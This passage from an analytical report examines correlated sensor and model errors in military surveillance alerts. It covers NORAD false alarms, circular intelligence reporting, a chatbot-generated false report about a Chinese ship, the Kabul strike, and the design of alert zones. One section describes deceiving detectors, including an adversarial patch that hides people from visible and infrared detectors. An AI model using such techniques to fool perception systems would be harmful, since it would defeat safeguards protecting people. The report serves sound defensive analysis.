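Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers cannot establish independence by experiment when a system must almost never fail. Independence is easier to test for surveillance alerts because false alarms are common. In 10,000 empty windows, the example sensors should produce about one joint false alarm if they are independent and about eleven if ρ is 0.1.

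Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of any problem are harder and cause everyone to make mistakes. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had formalised a similar idea in 1985. They gave each input a difficulty θ, the chance that a separately written program will fail on it. Two such programs both fail on that input with probability θ². The average of θ² over all inputs equals the square of the mean difficulty plus its variance. If some inputs are harder than others, two programs will therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never influenced each other.

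### Weather and clutter

The same reasoning applies to sensors, with weather as the source of difficulty. Suppose the weather is bad for 5% of the month, and each sensor raises false alarms in 15% of empty windows during bad weather and about 0.26% otherwise. Each sensor's average false-alarm rate is still 1%, and the two sensors' errors are independent within each kind of weather. Yet the pair produces about 1,130 joint false alarms, all but seven of them in bad weather.

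In a 30-day month, those false alerts arrive within 36 hours, about one every two minutes. Reviewing them at two minutes each would fully occupy one person. During the rest of the month, about 77 real alerts arrive with only seven false ones, so more than 90% are real, and the monthly average of 7% doesn't describe either period. These figures assume that the sensors detect threats equally well in all weather, which is optimistic. Designers who know that the weather is the shared cause can keep the ordinary rule for calm days and ask for additional evidence in bad weather.

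Using sensors that rely on different physical effects removes part of the problem. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues faults in the cameras, radars and lidars (laser range-finders) of self-driving cars. Cameras suffer from glare, darkness and bad weather, while radar is largely immune to poor light and copes well with rain. But radar has its own weaknesses, such as ghost targets created when its signal bounces off several surfaces. On the road near the base, wind shaking a tree could still create both movement in the camera's image and a moving reflection on the radar.

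*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), also about automated vehicles, recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers instead of by the number of sensors. A second camera helps if the first has a cracked lens, but neither works in thick fog.

Sensors that work on different physical principles can also share errors because they are installed together. Possenti and colleagues cite separate studies of temperature changes that throw lidar and radar out of calibration, and two sensors on one mast share its heat, vibration and power supply. Moving them apart helps with all of these but makes their detections harder to match.

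Repeated observation from one place gives limited protection against false alarms. In an Arms Control Wonk post on infrared satellites, Forden imagines a storm front crossing the edge of the Earth as the sun lights one thunderhead after another. The moving glint could resemble a missile's path. He guesses that more frequent images would make such a coincidence less likely, but he would still want a second view.

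### Clocks, maps and second looks

A shared clock or map can make both sensors wrong about when or where something happened, even if they identify it correctly. If both take their time from one receiver that is a minute slow, their detections of the truck still match. But at 40 km/h the truck travels about 670 metres in a minute, so a patrol sent to its predicted position would go to the wrong place. Separate clocks would expose the error because their times would disagree. They must be closely synchronised, though, since a difference of a few seconds can push two detections of the same truck outside the matching gate. If both clocks depend on satellite navigation, the same jamming can also affect both. A shared map error does the most harm near a zone boundary, where it can put the truck on the wrong side.

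Cueing means using one sensor's detection to point another. The rule described earlier includes cueing, because a lone detection inside a zone sends a second sensor to check. The sensors' errors become correlated if the second sensor's software accepts weaker evidence because the first has already detected something, but passing on the location does not by itself correlate them. If the camera's false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 10% at the places the radar flags, the pair will produce about 1,000 joint false alarms instead of 100.

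Repeated checks can cause the same problem even if the threshold stays the same. If each look has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, ten looks have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one. An instruction to "test again" therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts. Designers can also send the camera only the radar's coordinates, without its label, and apply the usual threshold. This keeps the radar's report from biasing the software, but an operator who steers the camera will still know that something prompted the search.

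### The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In 1979 the United States used both infrared satellites and radars to detect the same missiles. This protected well against an error in one sensor, but less well against an error in the computers that handled the sensors' data. A single-sensor error occurred on 3 October that year, when a radar at Mount Hebo misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile.

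On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters showed a mass Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which presents declassified documents, software simulating an attack had somehow passed from a test into the live warning display. The same information appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Six minutes later, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation.

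The simulated attack had entered the system downstream of the real sensors. If it included both satellite and radar reports, it would have passed a two-sensor test on the computer's output. The safeguard was people who could still check the sensors directly. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated. According to the congressional audit office's report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), the remedy was a separate test facility, which cost $16 million.

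*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980, a faulty integrated circuit, whose price the National Security Archive puts at 46 cents, replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

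At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that the count soon reached 200. The display later showed 2,020 missiles as detected by the early-warning radars. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. NORAD's own screens showed no missiles because their data came by another route.

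Hart and Goldwater report that staff at every command post realised within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were receiving different figures. The figures differed because the fault was random. A fault that added the same number to every message would have made the displays agree.

An attack by land-based missiles was also harder to confirm than one by submarine-launched missiles. The radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles and the satellites sent their data directly to all four main command posts as well as through NORAD. Data from the other sensors went only to NORAD, whose communications equipment GAO called the single most critical element of its computer system. For a land-based attack, the other command posts could therefore check the satellite data themselves but had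 to rely on NORAD for the radar data.

In the best-known story from these alarms, an aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that 2,200 missiles were coming. A minute before Brzezinski meant to wake the president, the aide called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive, following a memoir by Robert Gates, dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

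A software change after the alarm of 3 June failed to prevent a repeat three days later. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, and changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with data arriving directly from the sensors.

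Comparing the results from the camera and radar near the base on a path that bypasses the main computer would catch corrupted messages and stray test data. It would not catch mistakes that both sets of software contain, which Knight and Leveson found to be common even among programmers who had never spoken to each other.

### Models that learn the same errors

When two cameras send their images to one model, an error in that model can affect how both images are interpreted. If the model's training examples included many rocket launchers and few trucks carrying pipes, it may label the pipes as a launcher from both angles. Two models trained on the same images can also share this mistake.

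In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described such a case, according to the news site Defense One. Developers had trained an experimental target-recognition model on images of a single missile from an oblique angle. It then received images of several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence was about 90%. The figures come from spoken remarks, with no details of the sample or scoring, and the technology has changed considerably since. The example still shows how poor training data can make confidence scores misleading. A second model trained on the same oblique views might have made the same errors with equally high confidence.

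*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) treats this brittleness as a continuing problem. Its example is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also warns that developers may tune a model to the place where they test it and so make it worse elsewhere, even in environments its training data covered.

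Training models on different data should reduce shared errors, but only testing can show by how much. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) reports experiments in which neural networks were given views of three-dimensional handwritten digits from different directions. The results did not justify assuming that the networks' errors were independent, even though their views differed. According to the paper, this finding does not directly apply to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar.

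Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose a way to measure the overlap and tried it on images from a driving simulator. "Coverage" is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and "certainty" is the share that all of them get right. Suppose two detectors examine an image containing a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Coverage is two-thirds and certainty is one-third.

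Every voting rule must score between those two figures. The "both" rule detects only the person, and the "either" rule also detects the bicycle, but no voting rule can detect the dog. Nagao and Machida point out that very high certainty has a drawback, since detectors that nearly always agree add little to each other.

Much of the recent evidence on shared errors concerns language models, so it applies to surveillance only by analogy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another collection of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

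Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after accounting for those connections. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Buying the two best models from different companies may therefore provide less independence than a buyer would expect.

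For a yes-or-no alarm, how often two models err on the same case matters more, because there is only one wrong answer they can give. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this by taking all the comparisons in which at least one model is wrong and calculating the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For false alarms from the example sensors, that share is 0.5% if the sensors err independently and 5.8% if ρ is 0.1.

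*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. These figures compare the sizes of errors in probability forecasts, so they can't be used directly in the false-alarm formula. But they suggest that asking three models to review the same report may be little better than asking one.

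### Deceiving both sensors

An opponent can create a shared error on purpose. Falcone and colleagues distinguish between inserting false data into warning systems to hide a real attack and inserting it to invent one. Under the "both" rule, an opponent can hide a truck by defeating only one sensor, since the alert needs detections from both, but has to deceive both sensors to create a false alert.

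In 2023 Xingxing Wei and colleagues reported that a single physical patch could hide people from visible-light and infrared detectors at once, with a success rate of roughly 70%. Such a patch threatens the "either" rule most, because that rule fails only if both sensors miss the person. Under the "both" rule, hiding from the visible-light camera alone would have been enough to prevent an alert. The result doesn't establish that the same method would work against radar, or that an opponent could use it to make sensors detect a launcher that isn't there.

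When both sensors observe a convincing dummy launcher, they correctly detect a large object of the right shape. Their agreement is evidence that something is there, but it doesn't distinguish the dummy from a real launcher. Another kind of evidence, such as engine heat or crew movements, may do so until the opponent learns to imitate that too. Separate communication links and authenticated messages make it harder to corrupt both feeds with false data sent through a network. Falcone and colleagues still regard a false signal across several systems as a possible weakness of their own proposal to delay a nuclear response until better evidence arrives.

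### Whether an imperfect pair is still better than one

Someone defending the two-sensor test could accept all of this and still argue that two partly independent sensors are better than one. The example supports that argument for the commander's workload. With a correlation of 0.1, the pair sends about 39 alerts a day, while one sensor would send 336. The pair avoids about 990 false alarms for each extra threat it misses, compared with 1,100 if the errors were independent.

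*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines "redundancy effectiveness" as the fraction of the gain expected from independent failures that a vote actually delivers. In the example, independent sensors would remove 9,899 false alarms and the correlated pair removes 8,909, so the pair's effectiveness is 90%. However, only 7% of the correlated pair's alerts are real, compared with 45% for independent sensors, so each alert is much weaker evidence.

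Studies of software written by language models also find partial gains from combining versions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It cites another in which combining models delivered less than half the improvement expected if the models failed independently, and the result depended heavily on the choice of models.

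A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to tell which one. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

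A pair of sensors should therefore be compared with the best single sensor at its best setting. One such setting, from the earlier example, requires an unusually clear camera image, and the camera alone then detects 60 of the 100 threats with about 100 false alarms. Independent sensors detect 81 threats with the same number of false alarms. At a correlation of 0.1, the pair still detects 21 more threats than the strict camera, but it sends about 990 more false alarms. Near a base where one missed rocket could kill people, the extra false alarms may be acceptable. The staff would then need to know that about three of the 39 alerts they receive each day are real.

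## Intelligence reports that repeat one source

Alerts often reach a commander's staff together with written reports, whose independent sources are harder to count than sensors. A camera and a radar are two pieces of equipment, but two reports about the same truck may come from two witnesses, or the second may just reword the first. Circular reporting occurs when one original source reappears in several reports and people count it as several sources.

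Before the 2003 Iraq war, an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on his statements, according to the presidential commission that examined the intelligence failure in 2005. Curveball later admitted that he had made the story up.

### From one image to five reports

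The same thing could happen on the road near the base. At 02:14 the camera's software labels the object on the truck a rocket launcher, and an analyst reports a "probable rocket launcher". An officer preparing the shift summary leaves out "probable". An allied liaison officer translates the report for his headquarters, which includes it in a bulletin that comes back to the base in English. Meanwhile the base has warned the local police by radio, and the police report a launcher on the road. An AI tool then reads all of this along with the radar log and writes an assessment that "several sources" have reported a launcher.

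A provenance tree traces each document back to the observation it came from:

```
camera image, 02:14: "rocket launcher"
└── analyst's report
    ├── shift summary
    ├── allied bulletin (translated twice)
    └── radio warning to the police
        └── police report

radar track, 02:14: "vehicle, moving"

AI assessment: draws on everything above
```

Five documents now mention a launcher, but only one original observation supports that claim. Two support the weaker claim that a vehicle is on the road. Each claim therefore needs its own count of original observations, since the AI assessment contains both.

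A straight copy keeps the original wording, so a reader or a simple text comparison can recognise the common origin. A summary tends to drop the source and any expression of doubt. Translation changes the wording, and AI fusion (combining many inputs into one new text) can remove the source, the doubt and the original wording at once. If someone files the AI assessment in the database that the tool searches, the next search will find it and may treat it as a sixth source.

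A pure copy of a detection should leave the odds of a real threat unchanged, because the person passing it on would have done so whether or not the launcher was real. In the earlier example of a million windows, the correct chance of a real threat is 0.9%, however many times the detection is copied. A tool that counts one copy as a second detection will put the chance at 45%, and with two copies it will give 99%.

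A person who checks a claim before repeating it adds some evidence. Suppose the officer replays the video before writing the summary, and would pass on 95% of real launchers but only 30% of false ones. The summary then multiplies the odds that the launcher is real by about three, raising the probability from 0.9% to nearly 3%. The officer can catch a mistake by the model, but is judging the same image, so the check offers little protection against a good dummy launcher.

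### What a record must carry

Software can draw the tree only if each record carries more than its text. At a minimum, it needs:

- its own identifier and those of the records it draws on
- how the author used each one (copied, translated, summarised or drew a conclusion from it)
- its separate claims, each linked to the records that support it
- for an original observation, the sensor or witness and the time and place
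- the person or AI model that wrote it, with the model's version
- what the author already knew about the case

The count is then fairly simple:

```
for each claim:
    follow its links back to the original observations
    merge any that are the same observation
    count the separate sensors or witnesses that remain
    if a link is missing: show "origin unknown" and do not count it
```

Without the last line, a copy that lost its label would count as a new source. The merging step also has to distinguish observations from sensors. Two images taken ten minutes apart by one camera are two observations from one sensor, so they do not satisfy a two-sensor test.

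A standard way to record sources has existed since 2013, when the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a vocabulary for recording where information came from and who or what produced it. Secrecy is the harder problem. An intelligence service won't name its informant to everyone who reads a report, but it can attach a code that stays the same in every report from that person. Software can then detect a shared source without the informant's name. This fails if two services use different codes for the same informant, or if an ally removes the codes before sharing its reports.

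### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case on CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Nearly everything publicly known about it comes from their four anonymous sources.

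It began when an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, Știrile ProTV's detailed Romanian version of the CNN story, traces the manifest information to Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government databases and gave the false answer about nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and distributed it.

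Commanders treated the report as accurate because it was formatted like any other, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They prepared to intercept the vessel. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air.

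Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely. They found that AI had generated it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the boarding.

A human review of how the report had been made caught the error. No public account explains what prompted the review. It may have been a routine step before any boarding, or one officer may have had doubts, and how reassuring the outcome is depends greatly on which it was. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* adds that there is no information on what verification took place before the report reached the boarding force, or on whether the analyst knew the chatbot's interpretation was wrong.

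CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One source said this was not the only such error since the tools began spreading through the intelligence community. Some older intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, blamed the pressure analysts face to produce and share reports faster.

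The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. A defence official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". CNN's sources, however, said that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying what they produce.

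As far as anyone has disclosed, a provenance tree of the report would have shown no original observation behind the claim about nuclear components. In ordinary circular reporting, by contrast, people count one observation several times. The manifest and the intercepts were inputs, but the claim first appeared in the chatbot's answer. Had the report stayed in circulation, another analyst could have asked a chatbot about the same ship and received the same false claim, now sourced to an official intelligence report.

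### One CNN story in many outlets

News coverage of the case also repeats the same sources. Seven other outlets carried versions of the CNN story, including The Straits Times, which ran an account by the news agency AFP as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). All seven accounts of the incident itself trace back to the same four people. It isn't clear whether each of the four witnessed part of it or whether some heard about it from the others.

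Some details changed as outlets retold the story. In most versions, one source called the report "entirely false" and added that it had "almost started a war". TechRadar attributes the second remark to "another source", which turns one source into two. According to the Jerusalem Post, a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, whereas in the other detailed versions a special operations analyst wrote it and officials discovered the problem.

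The Daily Beast quotes a former senior official who described the government's internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". Știrile ProTV's Romanian translation changes the lipstick to a coat of paint. Someone who translated the Romanian back into English and searched for matching phrases might well conclude that two officials had made similar remarks.

Journalists made these small errors while working quickly from a published text that anyone can look up. Intelligence staff often can't look up the original, because it is secret or belongs to another service.

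### Whether two sensors would have stopped the boarding

The combined rule governs alerts from sensors, so it probably would not have applied to this analyst's report. But Maven also takes in documents, and a designer could apply the two-sensor test to written reports. The definition of a sensor would then determine whether the test would have blocked this one.

The report passes if open-source material and signals intelligence each count as one sensor, because the chatbot drew on both. It fails if the test requires two original observations of the same thing, since there was apparently no original observation of nuclear components. Adding ordinary sensors to the first version of the test would make the report look better supported without improving it. A drone's camera and a radar would both have confirmed that a ship was there, but neither could have detected what was in its hold.

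However, the strict version, which discards every report without two original observations, has a serious drawback because it could also block a true warning. If the ship really had been carrying parts for a nuclear programme, two sensors would probably not have detected them, since radiation detectors work only at short range and many components, such as centrifuge parts, are not radioactive. It is better to treat an uncorroborated report like a lone detection from the camera and look again, in this case by having someone read the manifest itself before any aircraft take off.

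### The Kabul drone strike

Provenance records would have done much less to prevent the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, because the people watching misinterpreted real observations.

Three days after a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and many Afghans, the American military fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the city. It had intelligence that the Afghan branch of Islamic State would attack again and might use a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. American drones had followed this one for about eight hours. The missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US-based aid organisation, and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

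Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, investigated and presented his findings that November. He found no violation of law and concluded that the people involved had sincerely believed they faced an imminent threat. He attributed the mistake to execution errors combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes.

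Over the day, the car stopped at several addresses and men loaded containers into it. Someone expecting a bomb could have thought the containers held explosives. The New York Times later reported that they had held water. Said also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, although viewers would have had to be looking for one to notice.

Some made-up figures show how this kind of error builds up. Suppose the odds that a car carries a bomb start at 1 to 100, and the driver then does five ordinary things that attackers and aid workers are equally likely to do. None of them should change the odds. But if suspicious analysts count each one as doubling the odds, they end up at 32 to 100, or a 24% chance, and an innocent driver looks more dangerous the longer they watch him.

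A provenance tree would correctly count five original observations in this case. A second camera would not have helped much, because it would have recorded the same men loading the same containers. A record should therefore include what the observer already knew, so that a reviewer can at least see that every interpretation came after the first suspicion.

### Labels, separate analysts and contrary evidence

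These cases call for different remedies. Provenance labels work best against copying, because software can check them in well under a second and correct the count before an alert goes up. They might also have exposed the ship report earlier, if they were specific. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel had used GenAI.mil, one of the department's generative AI services, generating tens of millions of prompts in five months. At that scale, a label stating only that AI had helped would appear on many harmless documents, and readers would soon ignore it. A useful label would show whether AI formatted the report or supplied its main conclusion.

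Separate analysts are a better protection against a shared interpretation. In Kabul, a second team could have watched the video without being told why anyone was following the car, and recorded what they thought was happening before talking to the first team. This takes people and time. The second team also has to work from the original material, since two analysts who ask the same chatbot the same question may get the same mistake. Withholding the background may also deprive the second team of true and important information. Revealing it after they have written down their first judgement, and then letting them revise that judgement, can limit this problem.

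In a deliberate search for contrary evidence, someone on the staff has the job of assuming the suspicion is wrong and asking what the camera or the database should then contain. Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias before a strike, and a reviewer with this job might have looked for children in the courtyard.

Chatbots make the search more important because they can find supporting material for almost anything. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) quotes a Princeton paper from February, which found that a popular chatbot's default responses affected users much as confirmatory evidence did, increasing their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

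Suppose a database holds 1,000 items about a ship, and one item in 50 looks suspicious by chance. A tool that searches only for suspicious items will find about 20 for an innocent ship. If a guilty ship would typically produce 25, finding exactly 20 is about 1.7 times as likely for an innocent ship as for a guilty one (assuming the items turn up independently). A commander who receives only the 20 items cannot know this. The tool should therefore also report how many it finds for comparable ships that nobody suspects.

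People checking a target also need access to contrary evidence. In late February 2026, an American missile struck a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators identified two central failures: a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not communicate with each other, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The note had already identified the target as a school, so a more sceptical reading of the target file might not have been enough to prevent the strike.

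The remedies also take different amounts of time. If a rocket crew is near the base, staff may have only a minute or two, which is enough for a provenance count but not for a second team or a thorough search. The system can still send the alert immediately, with a note that it rests on one original observation, while others keep checking. Intercepting the ship would have taken far longer than a rocket takes to launch, and staff could have read the manifest in that time.

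## How a pre-authorised zone is drawn, approved and checked

The two-sensor test concerns what is on the road now, such as a truck. The zone test applies a decision, perhaps made weeks earlier, about which places deserve a commander's attention. The person who made that decision could not have known about the truck, so the record they signed must already contain everything the software is to take into account.

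### What the record contains

No public standard for such a record appears to exist, so the one below is a reconstruction for the road near the base.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Six corners, listed in order |
| Map reference system | WGS 84, the system that GPS uses |
| Altitude | From the ground to 150 m above it |
| Start and expiry | 1 March, 18:00 to 15 March, 06:00 (UTC) |
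| Permitted object types | Rocket launchers, armed vehicles |
| Excluded sites | The base's own vehicle park |
| Approving authority | The base commander, by name and post |
| Evidence date | 26 February (latest patrol report used) |

Coordinates need a stated reference system because the same latitude and longitude can mark points more than 100 metres apart under WGS 84 and ED50, an older European system. The evidence date needs its own field because a commander can sign in March using photographs from January. A reader who sees only the signature date will then think the zone is more current than it is.

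The zone test depends on an object's type as well as its location, because only permitted types can pass. If the list of permitted types includes launchers but not ordinary trucks, the software has to rely on the camera's label to apply it. If the camera mislabels a truck carrying pipes as a launcher, that one mistake helps the truck pass both the sensor test and the zone test.

The field for excluded sites is the easiest to get wrong, because exclusion has a different purpose on a targeting map, where staff mark a school so that nobody fires at it. If alert software suppresses alerts around marked sites, it won't report a launcher parked beside the school, which is the launcher a commander most needs to know about. An alert rule should instead exclude places that set off alerts for harmless reasons, such as the base's own vehicle park. The school should stay inside the zone, with a label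 that appears on any alert near it.

An analyst could propose a boundary based on past attacks and the range of the rockets. A second officer would compare it with recent images, and the base commander would sign a numbered version. The software should load only that version, because moving even one corner afterwards would leave the commander's signature on a zone the commander never saw.

Working with allies makes it harder to determine who can approve a zone. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, imagines an Australian commander with ninety seconds to decide on a strike recommended by a partner country's AI tool. The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, and the article argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet answer the question. There is a similar doubt about whose standard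 applies, though less is at stake, when one country's alert software loads a zone that another country approved.

### How software tests a location

Suppose the zone follows a bend in the road and is shaped like an L. Its corners, in metres east and north of a survey mark, are (0, 0), (2000, 0), (2000, 1500), (1200, 1500), (1200, 600) and (0, 600). The software then takes four steps:

1. Check that the approval was in force when the sensors detected the object, which may be earlier than when the report arrived.
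2. Convert the object's location into the zone's map reference system.
3. Draw an imaginary line due east from the location and count how many edges of the boundary it crosses. An odd number means that the object is inside, and an even number (or none) means that it is outside.
4. Check the altitude, the object type and the excluded sites.

A truck at (1500, 900) is inside the zone because a line drawn east from it crosses only the edge at 2000. The line from a truck at (600, 900) crosses the edges at 1200 and 2000, so that truck is outside. Counting crossings works because each one takes the line into or out of the zone, and the line always ends outside it. A test that only compared each truck's position with the zone's outermost coordinates would have put both trucks inside.

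A line that passes exactly through a corner touches two edges and can make the count wrong. Programmers avoid this by counting an edge only if one end is above the line and the other is on or below it.

This gives a definite answer when the position is known exactly, but sensors only estimate it. The camera's position errors in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 30 metres in each direction. If it places the truck 20 metres inside a long, straight edge, the chance that the truck is inside the zone is about 75%. Near a square corner, 20 metres from both edges, the chance is only 56%. Combining the camera's estimate with the radar's, weighted by accuracy, reduces the standard deviation to about 27 metres. For the same estimated position, this raises the chance at the straight edge from 75% to 77%. For an irregular boundary, the software can generate a thousand possible positions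 around the estimate and use the share that fall inside as the probability.

Someone then has to choose how likely it must be that a truck is inside the zone before it passes. A threshold of 10% passes trucks that appear up to 38 metres outside a straight edge, while a threshold of 90% blocks trucks that appear less than 38 metres inside it. A low threshold is usually the cautious choice for an alert, although a high one is for a weapon.

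The age of a report can affect the accuracy of a truck's location more than sensor error does, so the software should test the truck's predicted position against the zone, as it does when matching detections. The software should also use a lower threshold for dropping an alert than for raising one. Otherwise, the alert will switch on and off repeatedly when a truck is parked near the zone's edge.

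Palantir claims that its commercial platform MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors, can automatically notify users when conditions they have set are met. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim but warns that journalists often echo Palantir's marketing without much scrutiny. A user could presumably set a zone as one of those conditions, but that possibility does not show that any military has combined a zone with a two-sensor test.

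### What a zone does to the number of alerts

In the example of a million windows, two independent sensors produced 81 true alerts and 100 false ones. Suppose the zone contains 80% of the threats but only 5% of the threat-free windows, and the sensors work equally well inside and outside it. About 65 of the true alerts and 5 of the false ones then come from inside the zone, so 93% of the alerts that reach the commander are real. If the sensors' false alarms have a correlation of 0.1, the commander receives the same 65 true alerts but about 55 false ones, so 54% are real.

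| Rule | Real threats escalated | Threats missed | False alarms escalated | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One sensor and zone | 72 | 28 | 500 | 13% |
| Two independent sensors | 81 | 19 | 100 | 45% |
| Two independent sensors and zone | 65 | 35 | 5 | 93% |
| Two sensors, correlation 0.1 | 81 | 19 | 1,090 | 7% |
| Two sensors, correlation 0.1, and zone | 65 | 35 | 55 | 54% |

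With either pair of sensors, 35 of the 100 threats are not escalated. Fifteen are inside the zone, but at least one sensor misses each one. The other 20 are outside the zone, and both sensors detect 16 of them.

An alert's location inside the zone multiplies the odds of a real threat by 16 (0.80/0.05). Agreement from a second sensor multiplied them by 90 when the two sensors' errors were independent, but by only about 8 when the errors had a correlation of 0.1. A well-placed boundary can therefore give a commander stronger evidence than a second sensor that shares the first one's errors, and it costs far less than a radar.

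But once two good sensors are in place, the zone saves little review time for each threat it screens out. With independent sensors, it keeps 16 detected threats from reaching staff and avoids 95 false alarms, or about six false alarms per threat. At two minutes per review, that saves staff 12 minutes for each threat screened out. At a correlation of 0.1, the saving is a little over two hours per threat. Adding the second sensor avoided far more false alarms, 1,100 for each extra threat missed.

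These numbers are a reason not to discard alerts from outside the zone. With independent sensors, about 111 such alerts arrive in a month, fewer than four a day, and one in seven is real. An analyst could easily review them all. At a correlation of 0.1, about 35 arrive each day and only one in 65 is real, so reviewing them all would be tedious but still possible.

The zone could also be drawn wider. If a larger zone held 95% of the threats and 30% of the threat-free windows, two independent sensors would produce 77 true alerts and 30 false ones inside it. The share of real alerts would fall to 72%, but 12 more threats would reach the commander, along with 25 more false alarms. Most people would accept that trade-off near a base that has been under rocket fire.

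All of this assumes that somebody knows where the threats are. An authority would have to estimate the 80% from past attacks and sightings, and if the cameras have mostly been pointed at the road, most of the recorded sightings will be on the road too.

### Kill boxes, fire-control areas and no-strike lists

Armed forces have for decades set rules about what is permitted in particular areas. These rules mostly control the use of weapons, so they are analogies for an alert zone. The descriptions below follow published American doctrine.

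| Measure | Its effect | Nearest equivalent for alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Kill box | Aircraft may attack surface targets inside it without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up | A zone from which alerts go straight to the commander |
| Restrictive fire area | Fire that exceeds stated limits needs that headquarters' agreement | A zone where alerts need additional evidence |
| No-fire area | Nobody may fire into it, except with that headquarters' approval or in self-defence | None; silence would hide threats |
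| No-strike list | Staff list protected sites, such as hospitals and schools | A warning label on the alert |

The kill box is the military measure closest in form to a pre-authorised zone. It covers a block of ground and the airspace above it for a limited time. In the 1991 Gulf War, each one measured about 30 nautical miles on a side. A kill box saves time because pilots and artillery units do not have to clear each attack with everyone else who might be in the way. The headquarters approves only this coordination in advance, so a pilot still has to identify an object inside the box and follow the rules of engagement before attacking it.

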